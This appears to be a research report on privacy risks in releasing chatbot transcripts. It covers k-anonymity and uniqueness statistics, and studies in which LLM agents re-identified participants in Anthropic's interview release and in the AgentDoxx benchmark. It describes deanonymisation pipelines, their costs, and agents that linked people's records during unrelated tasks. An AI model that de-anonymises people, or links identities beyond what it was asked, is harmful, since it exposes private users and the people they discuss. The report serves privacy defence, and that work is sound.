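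When eleven models masked sensitive words and phrases, each hid only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text hid more sensitive facts but also removed more harmless ones. The most thorough attempt, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, hid 81% of the sensitive facts and kept only 38% of the harmless ones.

Many of these policies concern business or government secrets, so the percentages don't measure how often a reader could identify a person. But masking can fail in the same way on a chat. If the software deletes the word "pharmacist" from the Eastmere transcript, a reader can still guess the job from the hospital and the disputed stock count.

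## How details that name nobody can identify a person

The pharmacist's transcript still contains a job, an age band and a mention of twins after "Denise Farrow" and "Eastmere" are removed. Researchers first studied how well such combinations identify people by using tables, where they could count how many people shared each combination.

### ZIP code, sex and date of birth

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87% of Americans were the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The estimate fell to 53% when ZIP code was replaced with town, and to 18% when it was replaced with county.

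Details that name nobody can identify a person because there are more combinations of details than people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations, while the city had 54,805 registered voters.

The 87% figure may be too high. Golle (2006) redid the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but couldn't explain why his results were lower than 87%. Golle also found that only 0.2% of people were unique when he used year of birth instead of the full date, and that the typical person under 50 was one of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, sex and birth year.

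Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) describes how a unique combination of details can identify someone in records that omit names. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, without names but with ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. Six people on it had the same date of birth as William Weld, the state's governor, counting Weld himself. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records.

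### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A released table is k-anonymous if at least k rows share each combination of values found in the columns that someone could match against outside data. The data holder can achieve this by making values coarser, such as replacing a full birth date with the year, or by dropping rows.

Sweeney's own example has 11 patients and k = 2. Grouped by the columns in Q, it looks like this:

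| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Medical problems in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath, chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension, hypertension |
| Black | 1964 | f | 0213* | obesity, chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | chest pain, obesity, short breath |
| White | 1967 | m | 0213* | chest pain, chest pain |

Nobody can tell the two women in the second row apart, but both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a Black woman born in 1965 is in the table, and roughly where she lives, therefore learns that she has it. This is attribute disclosure, one of the harms in Anthropic's threat model.

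Later researchers proposed two repairs. The first, l-diversity, requires every group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. In its simplest form, that means l different values, so the second and fifth groups fail for l = 2. But a group of 100 patients, 99 with hypertension and one with obesity, would pass for l = 2, and a reader could still guess almost any patient's diagnosis.

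t-closeness compares each group's mix of sensitive values with the mix in the whole table, and requires the distance between the two to be no more than t. If any two diagnoses count as equally different, the distance is the share of the group that would have to change to match the table. Hypertension makes up 2/11 of the table and all of the second group, so the distance is 9/11, or 0.82. A strict limit such as t = 0.2 would rule that group out. It would also hide much of what a medical researcher wants to know, since a table in which every group looks alike can't show that a disease is commoner in one of them.

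All three rules need someone to decide which columns belong in Q. Two data releases from 2006 showed how that decision can fail when a record is a long list of things a person did. AOL published searches by about 650,000 users with a number in place of each name, and reporters at *The New York Times* identified a woman in Georgia from her searches for local landscapers and for people with her surname. Netflix released anonymous subscribers' film ratings, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026), the attack compared two people's ratings, looked for the most similar pair, and accepted the match only if the similarity was high enough. Ratings of a handful of almost any films were enough to identify someone, although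 no single film was.

### Counting pharmacists in Eastmere

Suppose that Eastmere's 50,000 adults include 60 pharmacists, that a quarter of them are in their forties, and that 3% have twins at home. The expected number of people who fit the transcript is

60 × 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.45

The same calculation is often done in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of candidates. Singling out one adult in 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits. A detail that is true of a share s of people supplies log₂(1/s) bits:

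| Detail | Share of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 60 in 50,000 | 9.7 |
| In their forties | 1 in 4 | 2.0 |
| Twins at home | 3 in 100 | 5.1 |
| Total | | 16.8 |

The transcript supplies about 1.2 bits more than necessary, which is another way of saying that the expected number of matches is below one.

An expected 0.45 people sounds odd, because at least one person certainly fits: the one who wrote the message. The useful question is whether anybody else does. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give two formulas for this. If n is the population and p is the chance that a random person fits the description, then

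probability that the writer is the only match = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

probability that a match is the right person = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

Here n is 50,000 and p is 0.45 / 50,000. The probability that the pharmacist is the only match is 0.64, and the probability that an attacker who finds a match has the right person is 0.81. The second figure is higher because an attacker who guesses between two matching people will be right half the time. The transcript also says that the pharmacist works at the hospital. If 20 of the 60 pharmacists do, the probabilities rise to 0.86 and 0.93.

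Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, meaning that pharmacists in their forties are as likely as other pharmacists to have twins at home. They may well be more likely, since many people in their forties have children at home. If the true share is 6%, the expected number doubles to 0.9 and a match is right 66% of the time.

AI models make the same mistake when they estimate these numbers. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied the rates of autism and social anxiety as if they were unrelated, though autistic people are much more likely to have social anxiety. Their method, BRANCH, has a model order the details, identify which depend on which, and estimate each share given the details it depends on. On Reddit posts and ChatGPT conversations, its estimate of how many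 people fit the details was within a factor of five of the human answer 73% of the time. That is good enough for a rough screen, but for the pharmacist, a fivefold error could mean 2.25 expected matches instead of 0.45, and a match would then be right only 40% of the time.

Hiding the town helps a great deal. In a country of 50 million adults with the same proportions, about 450 people would fit the remaining details, leaving the attacker 8.8 bits short of identifying one person. But if the rest of the conversation reveals two more independent details, each true of one person in 20, the 450 would fall to about one.

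The number of bits in a set of details is a poor guide to how many people those details identify, because people aren't spread evenly and many can share the same combination. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* adds up 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and picking out one American takes less than 29. That total suggests nearly everyone should be unique, but Golle found that only 63% were. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, calculate that details carrying an average of 40 bits could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how uneven the spread is.

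### Why the remedy fails on free text

Sweeney assumed that a data holder can tell which columns also appear in outside sources, and warned that a mistake would make the release less anonymous than intended. A transcript has no columns to check, and *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) treats the possible types of quasi-identifier as unlimited. Its examples include a person's acquaintances, criminal convictions and past travels.

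Even finding the transcripts that share a detail is hard, because users word it differently. For example, one user writes "twins at home" and another writes that both children turned six on Tuesday. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives this variety of wording as one reason k-anonymity is impractical for text.

Transcripts can also contain many such details. Zheng and colleagues annotated posts and chats that averaged 139 words and four personal disclosures each. A long chat history could easily contain 20. Even if each disclosure were a plain yes or no, 20 of them would allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A million transcripts would then average about one per combination, but k-anonymity requires at least k transcripts in every combination that occurs. Any of the 20 details could also be public somewhere the company would not think to look, such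 as a hospital newsletter or a charity run's results page.

Suppose the company still tries to edit every transcript until it matches at least nine others. It might change "I'm a pharmacist at the hospital in Eastmere, in my forties, twins at home" to "I work in health care and have children". It would also have to remove the forged signature on the stock count, because nine other users are unlikely to have reported one. The transcript would then show only a health worker in a dispute with a colleague and the model's reply, "This is clear misconduct." A researcher could no longer judge whether the reply was sycophantic, because the facts it responded to would be missing.

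### Scoring direct and indirect identifiers separately

If quasi-identifiers can't be listed in advance, someone has to assess them one document at a time. Pilán and colleagues had twelve law students do this for 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each judgment, the students were given one named person to protect, and they marked every personal detail as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier that needed masking, or safe to leave in. A detail counted as a quasi-identifier if an outsider could plausibly know it. Someone's home town or hospital admission date would usually count, but the exact time of a trip to the grocery shop wouldn't.

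Of 155,006 marked mentions, only 4% were direct identifiers and 63% were quasi-identifiers. The students left the remaining 32% readable. A tool that removed every name, date and place would therefore have removed a lot of harmless text and missed physical descriptions and job titles that could help identify someone.

The benchmark gives a system two recall scores, one for each kind of identifier, because a single missed full name exposes the person however well the system handles dates. Each score counts people, places and facts instead of mentions:

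recall = items with every mention masked / all items that annotators said to mask

If a system hides "twins" in the pharmacist's message but leaves it in the model's reasoning, it gets no credit for hiding it. When the pharmacist is the person to protect, the transcript has no direct identifiers, and Denise Farrow's name counts as a quasi-identifier because she is an acquaintance. A pipeline that removes her name and the town but leaves the job, age band and twins scores two out of five (40%). The benchmark doesn't score how well a system protects Farrow herself, so a company would have to repeat the exercise with her as the protected person.

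The benchmark measures usefulness as precision, weighting each masked word by how hard it is for a language model to guess from the surrounding text. Needlessly masking an unusual diagnosis therefore lowers the score much more than needlessly masking "the". This is closer to what researchers care about than a plain word count, though a word that is easy to guess can still matter to a safety study.

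Annotators agreed on both the classification and the boundaries of a marked passage about 67% of the time. Some disagreements came from carelessness or doubt, but others were legitimate, since hiding either the pharmacist's job or the town might be enough. The team therefore kept every annotator's choices instead of settling on one answer key. Each judgment took about 22 minutes, so a million transcripts would take roughly 370,000 hours at that rate.

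### What an acquaintance can still learn

Xin and colleagues measured how much a reader can learn from text after software removes the identifiers. They used patient descriptions from US medical exam questions and conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A language model split each record into single facts. A simulated attacker was given reworded versions of three random facts from a record and searched the scrubbed collection for the record that best matched them. Another model then checked how much of the original record the attacker could learn from that match.

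Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details left 74% of the information in each collection available. The attacker found the right WildChat conversation 82% of the time.

Without scrubbing, the figure was 85% rather than 74%, so the tool removed 11 percentage points of what an attacker could learn. The unscrubbed figure was below 100% because the search sometimes picked the wrong record and the scoring wasn't perfect. The tool may have had little to find, since exam questions rarely name the patient and WildChat's creators had already redacted names. Much of the surviving information was harmless, such as normal test results, and a safety researcher would want most of it kept.

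Other methods did better on WildChat. Repeatedly using a model to find clues to personal attributes and rewrite the text to hide them left 54% of the information. Training a small model on the chats and using it to generate new ones left 17%, but the new chats are not records of real conversations between a user and a model.

The attacker in this experiment already knows three facts from the record it is looking for. A colleague at the Eastmere pharmacy would know such facts, but a stranger wouldn't. The colleague could use them to find the transcript and learn that the pharmacist accused Farrow of forgery and feared being fired. The study is therefore better evidence about the risk from acquaintances than from strangers, and it doesn't show how often anyone could link a record to a name.

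### From a unique record to a name

Uniqueness in a sample, uniqueness in the population and identification are easy to confuse. A person is unique in a sample if nobody else in the released data fits their description. The pharmacist may be the only pharmacist with twins in 1,000 released transcripts, but this means little, because other pharmacists with twins may not be in the release. A person is unique in the population if nobody else in Eastmere fits the description. A person is identified only when somebody attaches the right name to it.

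Defenders of de-identification argue that studies of uniqueness exaggerate the danger by skipping from the first or second of these to the third. When Sweeney re-identified volunteers in a genetics project in 2013, the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called the work important but denied that it indicted de-identification. Some versions of this argument are stronger than others.

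An attacker can often tell a good match from a doubtful one, even when the released data is incomplete. In a 2019 study, Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model to small samples of census and survey data and used it to predict who was unique in the full population. With 1% samples, when the model gave someone more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time on average. They put the chance that Sweeney had matched Weld to the right medical records at 77%. The chance was not higher because their model, built from census data, gave only a 58% chance that nobody else shared his ZIP code, sex and date of birth. If the records had also included his number of children, five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique.

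Whether people become much harder to identify as a dataset grows depends on the kind of data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four known locations would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Rocher and colleagues' 2025 scaling law uses an identification technique's success rate in small groups to forecast its rate in large ones, with a typical error of about 5 to 10 percentage points when the group is ten times larger. It forecasts that one face recognition system could pick the right person out of the world's population 62% of the time. Identifying authors by their writing style, by contrast, gets much harder beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. Style might therefore help someone choose among Eastmere's 60 pharmacists, but it would be of little use for finding one pharmacist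 in a whole country.

The reply is most convincing about the last step, finding the name. Weld's attacker had a list that gave names alongside the same three details as the medical records. No public list gives every adult's job, age and number of twins. Zheng and colleagues say of their own estimates that if only one person fits a post, a friend who knows those facts could recognise the writer, but a random internet user probably couldn't. The genetics project shows how large the gap between being unique and being named can be, even when good lists exist. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of the volunteers had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and Sweeney named 241 of them, or 42%, well below the 63% to 87% of Americans who are thought to be unique on those details.

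But 42% is still a lot of people, and the lack of a list protects the pharmacist only while building one is too much work. Someone would have to collect the hospital's staff pages, look for each pharmacist's social media accounts and check them for twins. Lermen and colleagues argue that AI agents can now do this kind of search with little human effort, which removes much of the protection. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026), an early test on real text, checked 1,250 anonymised interviews and verified matches to named people or their published work for 43 interviews, or 3.4%. Wen and Li had no list of the participants' real names, so they can't say how many people they missed.

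## Re-identifying scrubbed transcripts with AI agents

As recently as 2024, language models were poor at naming the people in anonymised documents. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2024), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested them on rulings from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which hides people's names before publication. Across 7,673 rulings, the models correctly named one person. The researchers tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on only the 50 most promising rulings, and it gave no names. They concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases.

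These models couldn't look anything up, so they had to rely on what they had learnt in training. When Nyffenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 a searchable collection of news articles, including about 100 on each case, it identified people in five of seven rulings, though it gave only one full name. The team chose those rulings because they had already identified the people by hand. They warned that the risk would grow as models gained search tools.

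A list of candidates helps an attacker in much the same way. *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to match masked clinical notes to a New York medical centre's database of several thousand patients. The model still matched 9% of notes to the right patient after the best of three masking tools had removed all the identifying details it found. But the model had the hospital's own patient records and was trained on other notes from the same hospital, so the attack is closer to what a rogue employee could do than what a stranger could. A stranger would need another source of candidates, and an AI agent with web search can look for them online.

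### The Anthropic Interviewer release

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude asked professionals how they used AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details, including names and the titles of publications.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists from their interviews. Each interview began with a request to describe a recent research project, and Claude's follow-up questions drew out more about the methods, the team and the timing. Li used a model to pick out the 24 interviews that discussed published work, then had an agent search the web for each publication. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the six were dissertations,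 which identify the participant because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a group of candidates.

In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, but the agent had found earlier papers by many of the same people. If the new paper is published, an agent could complete the match from the same interview. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

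The interviews contain statements that participants might not want attached to their names. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised their collaborators. Others described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules.

Other teams soon tried to re-identify people in the same release. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The team judged nine names correct and the other two wrong because those people's academic profiles contradicted the interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed the identities of six scientists, one of them partly because the interview described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public profile. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM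 Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 53 that they considered identifiable. In October 2026, Wen and Li put the number at 43.

### Why the rates range from 3% to 27%

| Study | Interviews attacked | Accepted matches | Share of those attacked | Share of the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists | 6 | 25% | 5% of 125 scientists |
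| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists | 9 | 27% | 7% of 125 scientists |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% of 1,250 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 |

Most of the difference comes from which interviews the teams tried to re-identify. The two high rates cover only scientists who discussed publications or past research, and who therefore probably had something public to match. As a share of all 125 scientists, the same results are 5% and 7%. Scientists are also easier to re-identify than most people. Wen and Li confirmed matches for a higher share of scientists than of the other two groups, and for only three of the 125 creative professionals.

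The teams also had different rules for accepting a match. The count of 53 includes cases where the agent narrowed the participant down to a small set of people, such as one paper's coauthors. For the count of 43, the agent had to name the same person in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two.

None of the teams had a list of participants' names to check their matches against, so their counts depend heavily on the rule for accepting a match. On Wen and Li's first pass, the agent reported high confidence for 124 interviews, or 9.9%. In 60 of these, it had found only Anthropic's dataset, and in three, a business. In the remaining 61, or 4.9%, it named an individual. Repeated runs eliminated many of those names and added a few, leaving 43.

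Repetition removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake four times, and it can miss people. The runs that named people directly used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more. So 3.4% is a reasonable estimate of the share of participants a cheap attack could identify from this release in 2026, though the true share who are identifiable could be higher. Tianshi Li worked on three of the four studies in the table, so they are not fully independent, but Lermen's and Ko's teams reached similar results for the scientists.

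### Anthropic's response

Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified in the dataset's description that consent covered the raw transcripts, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

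A spokesperson later made a similar argument in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* and said that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise if participants understood what they were agreeing to, but it is less clear that they did. Li points out that the full consent process isn't public, and that the workforce interview script included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants may also not have realised how much they were revealing, since the details came out gradually over many questions.

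Consent is a weaker defence for chat logs, because most chatbot users have never agreed to the publication of their conversations, and nobody asked the people they write about. A company that wants to share those conversations needs redaction that protects both groups.

### Matching thousands of people at once

Lermen and colleagues also developed a method for matching large numbers of online accounts. It has four stages:

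- Extract: a language model reads someone's posts and lists facts that might help identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
- Search: software compares this profile with those of all the candidates and makes a shortlist of the most similar.
- Reason: a model examines the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
- Calibrate: the method scores how likely each match is to be right, and the attacker discards those below a chosen score.

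The old attack on Netflix ratings worked similarly but needed tabular data, whereas language models can extract the same kind of information from ordinary prose.

The team tested the method on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and tried to match each profile to its owner's account among about 89,000. With the threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct (precision), the method correctly matched 45% of the people (recall). Recall was 4% without the reasoning stage, and 0.1% for a version of the Netflix attack.

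Enlarging the pool of candidates made re-identification only somewhat harder. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The team estimated by extrapolation that it would be about 45% with a million.

In a separate test, an agent searched the web for the names of 338 Hacker News users, working from profiles that again had no direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. At that price, an attacker could try to re-identify all 1,250 Anthropic interviews for $1,250 to $5,000.

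These users were easy targets because they had linked their accounts to their real names, so they probably weren't trying to hide, and because years of forum posts usually reveal more about a person than a single chatbot conversation does. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for people who do try to hide. They argue that an attacker's rate of wrong guesses should change less, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about other people.

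Even if it does carry over, precision can fall sharply when most people have no match to find. Suppose a share m of the transcripts come from people who are among the attacker's candidates. For these people, the attacker picks the right candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability w. For everyone else, the attacker wrongly picks somebody with probability f. Then

precision = mc / (mc + mw + (1 − m)f)

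Take c = 45%, and w and f both 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.45 / 0.455, or 99%. If only one person in 100 has a match, it drops to

0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.00005 + 0.00495) ≈ 47%

More than half of the names would then be wrong, even though the attacker judges each case as well as before. The attacker can respond by accepting only the strongest matches. In a test on Reddit accounts, the team estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

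Investigating a named person has become cheaper too. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles a dossier on someone from sources anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators on questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at an eighteenth of the cost. The agent was given names, so it didn't have to re-identify anyone, but the same kind of agent could check Eastmere's hospital pharmacists for twins.

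### AgentDoxx

Wen and Li created AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose names they knew, so that they could count the people an agent fails to identify. These people had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users take questions about their lives and work, and had linked to web pages about themselves. One model collected facts from those pages. Another used them to write interviews about using AI at work, in which about half of the facts came up naturally, either stated or implied. Wen and Li then redacted names and other direct identifiers.

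AgentDoxx's synthetic interviews look realistic. Thirty people judged whether interviews were real or synthetic, from a set of 50 AgentDoxx interviews and 50 real ones from the Anthropic release. They were right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 model configurations, 11 with web search and four without. They tested some models more than once, varying the amount of reasoning or turning search off. The agents could make up to ten searches per interview, and the team blocked results from r/IAmA. The five strongest configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, averaging between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview. Two of the five used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker could run them without a provider watching for misuse.

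Three models also identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learnt in training. A fourth, the older GPT-4.1 Mini, identified only 3%. Cutting off web access therefore helps, but it doesn't fully protect people prominent enough to appear in training data.

For the headline figures, an answer counted as correct if any name in it was right, and agents often gave several. Across six of the configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of all the names were correct. But when Wen and Li kept only the names the models had marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct.

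This makes a mass attack much more practical, since the attacker can ignore the uncertain cases instead of checking them all by hand. The attacker would miss some people, because Kimi K3 identified almost half of them overall but only 39% with high confidence. Not every model's confidence was reliable. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked as "high" were correct 44% of the time, compared with 97% for "very high".

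For agents with search, the main difficulty was finding a page that named the right person. When such a page appeared in the results, the agent identified the person 91% of the time. But even the most successful configuration found such a page for only 53% of the interviews.

That helps explain why people in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. The configurations found an average of 51% of professors and 6% of actors, counting only confident answers. A professor's university, research field and publications are usually online and together point to one person. A film credit is less identifying because an actor shares it with the rest of the cast.

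The 47–48% figure is weak evidence of the risk to typical chatbot users. Everyone in AgentDoxx had invited attention on Reddit and had public web pages, and the facts in the interviews came from those same pages. Most people are harder to identify. The pharmacist may appear on a hospital staff page, but that page is unlikely to mention twins or a disputed stock count. The 3.4% from the real interviews is probably closer to the risk for a mixed group of professionals, but those interviews were about work, and many chats are about health, family or money.

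### Masking, false details and privacy instructions

Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews, using 12 of the configurations. They chose only interviews in which at least one of the 12 had already identified the person. The table shows the share of people identified under each defence, averaged over the 12 configurations.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
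| Masking named entities | 62% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on past attacks had marked | 35% |
| Replacing details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

The team masked the interviews with Presidio, which changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role on a particular project. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the 143 masked interviews.

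The 85% is the share of already identifiable transcripts that remained identifiable after masking, not the share of all masked transcripts that agents can identify. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the 53 real interviews they had found to be identifiable. After Presidio masked them, agents could still identify 26 to 40, depending on the attacking model. That is about half to three-quarters of the 53, but only 2% to 3% of all 1,250 interviews. Presidio had less to remove from these interviews because Anthropic had already redacted them.

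Both tests suggest that masking does little for the people who most need protection. Masking also seems more effective when the attacker is weak. In AgentDoxx, it cut the success rate from 42% to 27% for GPT-4.1 Mini with search, but only from 97% to 85% for Kimi K3. A company that tested its masking against an old model could easily overestimate how well it protects people.

The team had more success when it replaced facts about each person with plausible but untrue ones, such as a different place or employer. This stopped every configuration on 44 of the 143 interviews, but at least one still succeeded on the other 99. Sometimes the replacements missed a passage that gave the same fact in other words. Several reasoning models also treated contradictions between true and false details as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

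The pharmacist's transcript has the same weakness after the software replaces "Eastmere" with "Calderwick". If the user later mentions a local bridge or bus route that the software doesn't flag as identifying, an agent could work out that the town's name is wrong and search in the right town.

False details can also lead an agent to the wrong person. If a pipeline replaced the pharmacist's town with another real town, an agent might find a hospital pharmacist there who has twins and connect that person to an accusation of forgery. Like any surrogates, false details also make it harder to check the facts in the model's responses.

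Privacy instructions had the largest effect on average, but a company can't rely on them once it has released a transcript, because the attacker decides what instructions the model gets. Their effect also varied. Two configurations, one using GPT-5.6 Terra and the other Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped identifying anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick's identification rate rose slightly, from 43% to 48%.

In 37% of the cases where models named nobody, the person's name had still appeared in the models' search results. In 58%, the answer described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find them with a search. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the correct name under these instructions, but it retrieved pages containing that name for 62% of the interviews.

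### Chat logs and search histories

Interviews and forum posts are only partial substitutes for chatbot transcripts. Ko and colleagues ran a small test on real transcripts. From 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, they had a model select 30 that raised privacy concerns, excluding those that were mostly about debugging or grammar. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent combined a rough location, an institution, a research topic and the timing of events, and correctly named one person.

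The team could confirm the name because the person belonged to their own group of at most 12 people. One person may have written several of the conversations, so the result can't be read as a rate of one in 30. It still shows that an agent can identify someone from ordinary chats after standard masking, although a researcher with publications is, again, relatively easy to identify.

Search histories offer some evidence about people outside research. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 histories from AOL's 2006 release, excluding any in which users had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. They confirmed identities for 10 (25%). Each history contained more than 200 searches, and the team had chosen ones with recurring places, jobs or interests, so this rate is far above what to expect for AOL users in general. Once an agent attaches a name to a history, all the other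 searches in it are linked to that person too, including those about illness, debt or family crises.

### Identification that nobody asked for

In all these attacks, someone was trying to identify a person. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people during ordinary analysis. Their benchmark, InferLink, gives an agent two small tables of invented people. One table is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. In the ordinary version of the task, the user asks something like whether customers who write reviews spend more money, without asking the agent to identify anyone.

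Claude 4.5 nevertheless linked the person's two records in 77% of these tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for the overlapping person without giving a name, the rates rose to 92%, 48% and 85%.

InferLink makes such links unusually likely because each table has only ten rows, there is always one match to find, and the tasks require the agent to use both tables. The experiment also used tables instead of transcripts and gave the agents no web access. It therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would name a real chatbot user by accident.

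Still, safety researchers increasingly use AI to read transcripts, because there are too many to read by hand. Suppose a researcher asks an agent with web search whether the model was right to tell the pharmacist to report Farrow. The agent might look up the hospital's rules on stock counts, find a page about the pharmacy staff, and include a likely name in its notes. A researcher who had promised not to identify anyone would then have done so unintentionally.

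Privacy instructions are useful here because the researcher, unlike an attacker, wants the agent to follow them. In Ko and colleagues' ordinary tasks, a privacy instruction reduced the linking rate to 7% for Claude 4.5, 5% for o4-mini and zero for GPT-5. It also lowered the models' task-completion scores by 5 to 10 percentage points. Names can still turn up in an agent's search results, so the researcher should also turn off web search unless the study needs it.

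## Deciding whether to keep one person's conversations together

Suppose the company also holds two years of the pharmacist's other chats. It could release them under one code, such as "User 4471", or mix them in with everyone else's. A shared code lets researchers see how the same person changes over time, but each additional conversation may also reveal something new about who that person is.

### What researchers lose without links

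Many studies don't need linked conversations. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) used 105,000 randomly sampled conversations to find out which work activities people use Microsoft's workplace chatbot for, and a researcher can identify the activity in each conversation without seeing the person's other ones. A researcher can also judge from the pharmacist's chat alone whether the reply was sycophantic.

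Dependence, gradual manipulation and repeated misuse are harder to see in a single chat than across a person's conversations. In a survey of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that how often people use a chatbot, and how their use changes, may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who asks for parts of a dangerous procedure in ten chats may look harmless in each.

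The 19 users in the delusional spirals study had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each. Moore and colleagues describe one user who got the chatbot to write a message meant to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept revising it. A researcher who saw only one of those conversations couldn't tell that this was a habit.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether Claude distorts users' beliefs, values and actions, analysed each conversation in isolation and calls this limitation "consequential". If a user sends a message that Claude drafted and expresses regret in a new chat the next day, the study misses the regret. It also found that signs of such distortion became more common during 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but could not determine whether users had become more vulnerable or more open, or whether different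 people were now giving ratings.

Linked histories can help answer that kind of question. Hicke and Tomlinson (*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. In a random sample of conversations from the same period, simple factual queries fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of this trend came from new users with different habits, and individual users changed very little. From the random sample alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that people were learning to use the chatbot for harder tasks. A rise in signs of dependence could also come from either new users or changes in existing ones, and each cause would call for a different response.

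Researchers also need links between a person's conversations to calculate what share of users show a behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Researchers with unlinked messages could calculate only the second figure.

### How harmless chats add up

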